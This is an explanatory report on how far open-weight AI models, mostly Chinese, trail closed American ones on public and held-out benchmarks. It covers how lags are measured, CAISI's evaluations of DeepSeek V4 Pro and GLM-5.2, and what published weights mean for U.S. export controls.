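# Whether open AI models can match closed ones, and what that means for U.S. control of the technology

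## What "open" and "closed" mean, and what a government could control

A trained artificial intelligence model is a large file of numbers called weights. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file, while developers of closed models keep it on their own servers and sell access to the running model. As of December 2026, the strongest models the public can use are closed and American, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and are some months behind. The research organization Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, put the average delay at four months in May 2026.

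Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, in large part to slow Chinese work on AI. A Chinese model that anyone can download, and that scores close to the best American ones, raises the question of what such measures still achieve. The debate turns on a handful of releases:

- 2017: the Transformer paper (Google)
- February 2023: Llama (Meta)
- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek)
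- July 2026: Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI)
- November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro weights (Moonshot AI)
- December 2026: Ergo (Amazon)

### How a language model comes about

A language model starts from a method, meaning a design for the network and a recipe for training it. The usual design, the Transformer, has layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength, and a mechanism called attention that picks out which parts of the input matter most. The connection strengths are called weights, and they are useless until the model is trained.

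The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model. They gather data from across the internet and clean it. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then makes the general model good at particular tasks, with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

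Finally, the developer turns the model into a service. It adds a chat interface, filters and tools, runs the model on servers, and gives customers access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests.

A model's service and its weights are separate releases, even when a company offers both. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026. The weights came out on July 27, and that day the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes. The K3.1 Pro service also came first, opening on October 23 with a promise in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* of full weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were out. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 by spending substantially more computing power on post-training, with no new pre-training.

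The parts of this process differ in how they move from one owner to another.

| Part | What it consists of | How others can get it | How its owner can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Designs and training recipes, in papers, code and the heads of staff | Read the paper or hire the people | Keep it secret; publication ends the secret for good |
| Data | Text, code and images, and the work of cleaning them | Copy the files or gather similar ones | Publish the model without the data |
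| Training compute | Chips, data centers, electricity | Buy, rent or build | Refuse to sell, ship or rent |
| Weights | A file | Download it or steal it | Keep it on guarded servers |
| Service | The running model, reached over the internet | Open an account | Close the account |

Training compute differs from methods, data and weights, which are information and can be copied for almost nothing. It requires physical chips that somebody has to make and ship, which is why export controls have concentrated on chips.

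Withholding a model's weights can also fail. A thief who copied them would have the same access as someone who downloads open weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025. A customer of a closed service can also collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

### Degrees of openness

A published method is an algorithm or training technique that its inventors have described publicly in enough detail for others to use. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), the notice for Kimi K3's release, named two current examples from the model's new design, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Moonshot then published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).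 A rival can use these techniques without K3's weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest current example, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Downloaders get the product of an expensive training run and can alter it, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data.

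Open-weight models can still come with conditions. Moonshot's license for the earlier Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who already has the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's Llama models, which the Llama license prohibited.

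A fully open source model has public weights, training data and code, which anyone may use for any purpose. Few developers release all of this. Apertus, a language model from a group of Swiss public institutions, is a current example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it among the projects that are highly transparent about their development. People often use the term "open source" more loosely. For example, the Beijing Municipal Government called Kimi K3 "open-source" in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), though "open-weight" is more accurate.

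A closed model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, is one whose weights stay with the developer. Closed models also differ in how much access outsiders get. Some developers let nobody outside use the model, some offer only an app, some offer an API, and some let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) without receiving the weights. These differences matter to a government worried about distillation, because outsiders can collect answers from any model they can use.

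### Three claims and the argument that joins them

Commentators drew different conclusions from Kimi K3. A speaker for Brookings, the Washington think tank, took it to mean that the gap between the United States and China was much smaller than people had thought. A Semafor columnist, writing about Chinese open models in general, thought that trying to enforce a ban on them would be futile. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an influential adviser, used Kimi K3 to argue against domestic regulation. According to Axios, in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he said the United States would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that the rest of the world ignored.

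Arguments of this kind draw on three claims: that training methods spread, that open weights match closed ones, and that the United States therefore loses control of the technology. Each could be true without the others. A company that knows every published technique but lacks chips will still train a weaker model. Open weights could match closed ones for reasons that have little to do with publication, such as their developers having distilled a closed model. Test scores can't measure loss of control, because control depends on what a government is able to do.

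Getting from the spread of methods to the loss of control takes several further premises. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The methods that produce frontier models, meaning the most capable ones publicly available, become known outside the companies that invented them.
2. Developers beyond the reach of U.S. law can also get the data and the training compute to use those methods.
3. The models they train come close to the best closed models within months.
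4. They publish the weights.
5. Nobody can recall published weights, and whoever holds them can run and modify them without permission.
6. The months that remain between closed and open models are too few to matter.
7. So the United States can no longer decide who has frontier AI or what they do with it.

Public debate focuses mostly on steps 1, 3 and 7, and the others tend to go unstated. Chip controls are meant to break step 2. If they worked completely, the argument would fail at that step even if methods circulated freely. Step 4 is a commercial decision that companies make for each model and can reverse for the next.

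Step 5 is the most certain of the seven, but a model the size of Kimi K3 will not run on a laptop, so having the file does not mean being able to use it at scale. Step 6 is more a judgment about value than a measurement. A four-month delay may not matter to a firm that wants cheap help with its accounts, but it may matter a good deal to a team hunting for software flaws before an opponent fixes them. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a longer delay in that field, of six to seven months.

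### The open-closed gap and the U.S.-China gap

Two measures describe the distance between open and closed models. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best open-weight and best closed models on the same date. Neither measure compares countries, but people often read them that way because the leading open and closed models largely come from different countries. The Decoder, in an account of work at Stanford, reported that nearly all leading Chinese models were open while the American frontier stayed closed. It also put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones, with a range of four to fourteen months since 2023.

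The two gaps have not always coincided. In 2023 and 2024 Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones, so the open-closed gap was then largely a distance between American companies. Today all four combinations exist:

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Ergo (Amazon) |
| Chinese | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |

A company can switch between open and closed models, as Alibaba has done. It withheld the weights of its top Qwen models from late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* described the same shift at Z.ai and attributed it to the companies' need to make money. Then on August 13, Alibaba published the weights of a flagship "Max" model for the first time, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights,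 Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

Amazon (2026) released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1. In the company's own comparison, Ergo trails China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight of nine public benchmarks, mostly by modest margins, and leads the other American open-weight models on coding. So Chinese models do lead among open models, but that lead may not last.

The distinction directly affects policy. A rule that stopped American companies from publishing weights would remove Ergo but leave Kimi K3.1 Pro available. A rule against Chinese models in the United States would leave Ergo available and remove Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only inside the country. Chip controls affect Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights.

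### Four powers of control

It is more useful to divide control, which Step 7 treats as a single thing, into four powers: denying a capability to others, delaying it, seeing who uses it, and withdrawing it. The developer of a closed model holds these powers first, and a government exercises them through the developer, by law or persuasion, if the company is within its reach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the controls a developer gives up by publishing weights: gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, itself a leading publisher of open weights, co-wrote the framework.

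Denying a capability means keeping it from someone permanently. The provider of a closed model can refuse a customer, and a government can order it to. A government has far fewer options once a model's weights are published. The published exclusion in U.S. export rules exempts technology and software that is already public. Websites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but determined users will find another copy. The remaining option is to restrict hardware. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, so at the frontier the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Those are also the actors that most concern a defense ministry.

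A government that cannot keep a rival from gaining a capability may still be able to delay it, and the lag between closed and open models is one rough measure of that delay. Chip controls can lengthen the delay, but they may also have helped Chinese models spread. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argued that a shortage of compute makes open release more attractive to Chinese companies, because a developer without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence when others run its model.

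How well a company can monitor the use of a model depends more on where the model runs than on its license. The provider of a closed model receives every request and can look for patterns of abuse, although it often knows little about what customers do with the answers. The developer of an open model can't see how people use weights they have downloaded and run on private machines. But many people use open models through a hosting company. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Ergo through Amazon's cloud service or download it and run it themselves. When customers use the cloud service, Amazon is as well placed to watch for abuse as the provider of a closed model, and so is an American cloud company that hosts a Chinese model.

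Publishing a model's weights completely ends the developer's power to withdraw it. A closed provider can cut off a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or retire the model. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based much of his case against open release on the argument that a developer can neither revoke access nor add safeguards once the weights are out, GZERO Media reported. Anthropic sells closed models, but the engineering point does not depend on that.

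The same fact attracts customers. An industry letter from that month, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, praised open models for giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on, and Amodei agreed in his statement for Anthropic that they give customers more control. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it whatever Moonshot later decides. China's government cannot recall published models either. Its commerce ministry has reportedly discussed export controls on model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Trivium China, and such controls could keep future models in the country.

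## The gap on public benchmark indexes

Most of the evidence for step 3 of the argument, that open models come close to the best closed ones within months, comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred programming problems with automatic checks. No single benchmark can track the gap for long. Once most models score near 100 percent, it no longer distinguishes between them, and models from 2023 would have scored close to zero on a benchmark hard enough for this year's models. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into an index that gives each model one score.

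### How an index is built

Two families of index supply most of the figures in the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project with researchers from Google DeepMind. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then:

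score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 percent, and its score approaches 100 percent as C rises above D. Nobody runs every benchmark on every model, so Epoch starts from an incomplete table of scores and finds the values of C, D and a that fit it best. Epoch can then compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

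The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a simpler weighted average. Its current version combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company sometimes changes the evaluations, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Kimi K2.6 led the open models in April 2026 with a score of 54. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), showed the newer GLM-5.2 leading with only 51, because the index had become harder in between. Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index with a common scale for comparisons across years.

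### A worked example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's May estimate of its ECI score alongside the scores of the relevant closed models.

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Closed | October 7, 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | March 5, 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | April 20, 2026 | 151.60 |
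| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | April 23, 2026 | 159.35 |

Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.60. The first closed model to score at least that high was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 153 days earlier, so the lag was five months. GPT-5 Pro had fallen just short. The best closed model available on April 20 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73, about 6 points more than Kimi K2.6.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap rose to almost 8 points, though the lag had grown by only three days. The score gap also widened on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) put the model 3 points behind the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the day it was released. Ten days later, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap to GPT-5.5 at 6 points. Points on one index do not convert into points on the other.

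A small difference in score can change the lag a lot or not at all, because closed models improve in jumps. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.4 points lower, it would have matched only GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have been 195 days. If it had scored 1.8 points higher, its lag would still have been 153 days. Both differences are well within the error, since Epoch's 90 percent interval for the model's score runs from about 148 to 159.

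Published scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole table as new results come in. The original Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 table. Its lag fell from ten months to seven, though the model itself had not changed.

### Epoch's estimates

Epoch reduces some of this noise by averaging over many days. In October 2025 it estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged three months and the score gap about 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it estimated an average lag of four months for the first five months of that year and an average score gap of 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The score gap ranged from about 6 to 9.5 points during those five months, depending on who had released a model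 last.

The two May figures look inconsistent. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9), but Epoch's lag was four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for when an open model has caught up. Epoch draws random samples from its benchmark scores, refits the index to each sample, and compares the open model with each earlier closed leader in every refit. The open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits, so it can qualify even when the closed model is probably somewhat better. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

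The best closed score rose by about 9 points in the six and a half months between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or nearly 17 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes a little under six months, which agrees with the stricter lag. Six months is therefore the better single estimate for early 2026, while four months is useful for identifying which closed models the best open one might already equal.

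Epoch's older estimate, from November 2024, put open models about a year behind closed ones, based on individual benchmarks and on training compute. Much of the drop to the later three-month estimate reflects the new method, because the three-month average reaches back to January 2023 and covers most of the same period. Epoch's seven-month average delay for Chinese models measures the gap between countries, not between open and closed models.

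Epoch's September scores can be used to calculate the same lag for Kimi K3, which came out after the May estimate. K3 scored 157.3 points. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 144 days before K3's weights. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model when K3's weights were released, was about 5 points ahead. By both measures, K3 was closer to the frontier than the typical leading open model of early 2026, at least under the stricter rule for measuring the lag.

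### Counting from the day the weights come out

The most recent measurement of the gap is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3 by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026). For each major open-weight release, he measured the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. He used scores from the Progress Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points.

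Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 points, level with Claude Fable 5, and was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. The leading American open model was therefore about three months behind the leading Chinese one.

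Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew in November because the count runs to the present day, so it rises by one day every day until someone releases a better open model. A graph of the lag has a sawtooth shape. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no other open model had passed it, the lag would have reached 194 days on November 3, and K3.1 Pro would have cut it to 64 days on November 4.

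Figures taken on release day, such as Raschka's 64 days, are the low points of this graph. Epoch's four-month average also includes the long climbs in between, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. The average is the better measure of how old the best freely available capability is on an ordinary day.

The lag also depends on the starting date. Counting from the day K3.1 Pro's service opened, twelve days before the weights came out, would make its lag 52 days. Indexes often use the earlier date because testers can use the model as soon as the service opens. Epoch's September table lists Kimi K3 under July 16, the day its API launched. Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for K3 on July 17 and could discuss its place among open models only as conditional on Moonshot releasing the weights.

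The date Moonshot released the weights is the one that matters for control, because after that it could no longer withdraw the model. The date the service launched matters more to a customer who wants good answers at a low price.

K3.1 Pro also scored higher relative to the frontier than any earlier model whose weights were open or about to be released. On the day the service opened, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

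### Whether the gap is closing

The semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis thinks open models catch up faster each time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, its analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They argued that each benchmark belongs to its own time, so they chose a separate set for each era, ran most of the tests themselves, and set the best result on each test to 100. They then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

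In the first era, the open model Llama 2 started with a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap only in July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. The reasoning era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, after eight and a half months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up roughly halves with each era.

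The trend rests on only three eras, and the gap for the last one depends on which model marks its start. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, but the analysts date the era from Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so by that measure the gap has shrunk from eight and a half months to six, which is less than a halving.

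The comparison also measures only how soon open models match the first product of an era, not how far the closed companies have advanced by then. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average, so by the time an open model matched the first one, several better ones were on sale. SemiAnalysis can therefore find that the catch-up time is falling even though Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four.

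Other counts do not settle whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The table compares lags at release for six open-weight models. The ECI column applies the simple rule from the worked example to Epoch's September scores, and the last column uses one or the other of the Artificial Analysis indexes.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on the ECI | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index |
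|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.1 months | 2.3 months (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 months | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8.5 months | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.1 months (Raschka) |

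The three models from 2026 were further behind than the three older ones on the ECI, but about as far behind or closer on the Artificial Analysis indexes. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the largest lag in the ECI column and the smallest that yaroslavvb recorded. The indexes disagree partly because they use different tests. The version of the Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used consists of benchmarks that are hard for today's models, so older models get similar low scores and their order is partly noise. The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek-V3 is therefore doubtful. On the tests that SemiAnalysis chose for that period, DeepSeek-V3 almost equaled GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old.

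For 2026, the indexes suggest that open models lag closed ones by between two and nine months, depending on the model and the index. This supports step 3 as written, since its claim is only "within months", but it isn't enough evidence to forecast that the gap will soon disappear or to conclude that chip controls are widening it.

### What the indexes leave out

The questions in many benchmarks are public, so developers can train for them. Cloutier and colleagues describe developers building practice environments that closely imitate a benchmark's tasks, then using reinforcement learning to raise the model's score in them. This raises the benchmark score more than it improves the model's usefulness. Every developer has a reason to do this, but Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suspects that open-weight developers tune harder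 for the public ones. If so, all the lags above are too short. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing body, estimated a lag of about eight months using a set of tests that included unpublished ones.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and that after correcting for this it was roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model of its size. He added that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but the firm's staff kept using Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to the better software around Fable and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

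Indexes also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss whatever the closed companies have built but not released. That omission makes the lag look shorter as well.

A slight lead on short questions can become a large one on tasks that take hours. If one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent, and neither can repair a mistake, the first will finish a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. Real models correct some of their errors, so the true effect is smaller. Recent indexes have begun to include long tasks. In one of Artificial Analysis' evaluations in April, models prepared presentations and analyses using code and a web browser, and Kimi K2.6 did much better than its predecessor. Most earlier scores don't include such tasks, so the older lags are a poor guide to how useful open models were as agents.

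Finally, an overall score can hide large differences between a model's abilities. Raschka lists the French model Mistral Large 4 at 26 points on the Intelligence Index, which is the average of its scores for knowledge work (41), general knowledge (32), coding (19) and science (13). A government worried about one dangerous skill learns little from that average. The lag in a single field can also be longer than the overall lag, as Epoch's finding of six to seven months for hacking ability suggests.

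## The gap on unpublished and government-run tests

Held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen, mostly show open models further behind than public benchmarks do. Epoch AI's index gave an average lag of four months for early 2026, while a comparison using private benchmarks gave eight to ten months.

Two government bodies publish much of the evidence. One is CAISI, part of NIST, the standards agency in the U.S. Commerce Department. The other is its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST is expanding this kind of work with a platform, announced in July, that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

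### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI (2026) called the model the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
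|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
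| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

In PortBench, CAISI's own test, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used the foundation's "semi-private" set, which a few outside parties may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated its score from those.

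V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three tests (the two held-out ones and the hacking challenges). On the other six, it was never more than 7 points behind. It beat Opus 4.6 on four tests, three in mathematics and one in science.

In DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's claim holds up on exam-style questions but not on the hacking challenges or the two held-out tests.

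### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The formula is like the one behind Epoch's index, but it applies to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and it has no slope that varies from one benchmark to another. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

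The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI measures ability in points, on a scale like chess ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28. Later CAISI reports define the scale more precisely than the May report, with 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. The May report uses a tripling of the odds for every 200 points, which gives a factor of 3^(460/200), or about 12.5.

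Two models can have nearly equal scores in mathematics and still differ greatly in ability. If V4 Pro solves a task 10 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 61 percent chance of solving it. If V4 Pro solves it half the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 93 percent. But if V4 Pro solves it 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can score less than 5 points higher, which is hard to detect on a 30-question test like OTIS-AIME.

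The ceiling does not fully explain why the gaps differ. Neither software test is close to its ceiling, yet V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on one and 34 on the other. A single ability score hides that difference, so the overall lag depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It weights all domains equally, and all benchmarks equally within each domain. Among the nine tests in the table, the three with the largest gaps would carry half the weight. A suite with more science and mathematics would probably have produced a shorter lag.

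### What V4 Pro costs

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, the word or piece of a word that developers charge for. GPT-5.4 mini's ability score was 749, close to V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

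CAISI left PortBench out of its cost comparison because its method could not handle partial scores. It left out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. It also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison omits the cost of failed attempts.

The choice of comparison model matters more than these omissions. CAISI excluded every American model that cost much more per token, and those are the models a customer would save the most by replacing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, used more expensive comparison models. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The newer GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so they don't show what it costs to run an open model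 on one's own machines.

### Objections to CAISI

The evaluation was called a "hit piece" in a popular thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Doolpa's piece also reported complaints about the choice of held-out benchmarks.

CAISI has an interest in the result because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, and a long Chinese lag makes those controls look effective. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, since its questions are private. CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's shows only tests on which V4 Pro lagged, although the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

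CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its test suite in advance rather than selecting benchmarks by their results. That rules out one kind of bias, but the tests it chose could still have happened to suit American models. CAISI also published scores that favor DeepSeek, and its finding on cost went against its earlier position. In NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance.

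Agreement from testers outside the government is more persuasive. V4 Pro is eight and a half months behind on Epoch's scores under the simple rule, almost the same as CAISI's figure, but only 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index. CAISI's estimate is therefore toward the high end of a wide range.

### A shorter lag for GLM-5.2

CAISI's next full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on June 16. The report compared its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

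Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and the 60 percent CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6 in the spring. GLM-5.2 did no better there than V4 Pro.

The fall from eight months to six may not be real progress, because CAISI had changed the tests. The July suite dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added a benchmark for writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. CAISI also found that scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI used the prompt, but a tester who did not know about it would have underrated the model.

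### Private and public benchmarks compared

In 2026, the people who run WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, made a broader comparison using eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. The best open models were eight to ten months behind closed models on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones.

They divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, they found the first closed model and the first open model to cross it, and counted the months in between. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025, so each threshold where these were the first closed and first open models to cross adds a gap of 4.3 months to the data. The data include about 110 gaps.

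This method can give longer lags than measuring from release day. A new open model may cross several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models crossed long before, and each of those counts. Kimi K2.5 crossed one threshold about ten months after closed models had, although the model as a whole was not that far behind. The eight to ten months should therefore be compared with the four to six months from the same method, not with Epoch's four. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the team had to judge which missing results mattered. It left most of those judgments to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled some.

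On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. That counts against SemiAnalysis's view that open models catch up faster in each era.

The measured gap can depend heavily on the choice of test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML's tasks and still had not matched o1-preview eleven months after its release. On SemiAnalysis's tests, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in eight and a half months.

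### Why private tests show a longer gap

The obvious explanation for the wider gap on unpublished tests, and the one Epoch suspects, is that open-weight developers tune their models harder for public tests. CAISI's two software benchmarks come closest to a controlled comparison, because they cover similar work and only one is public. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the unpublished PortBench.

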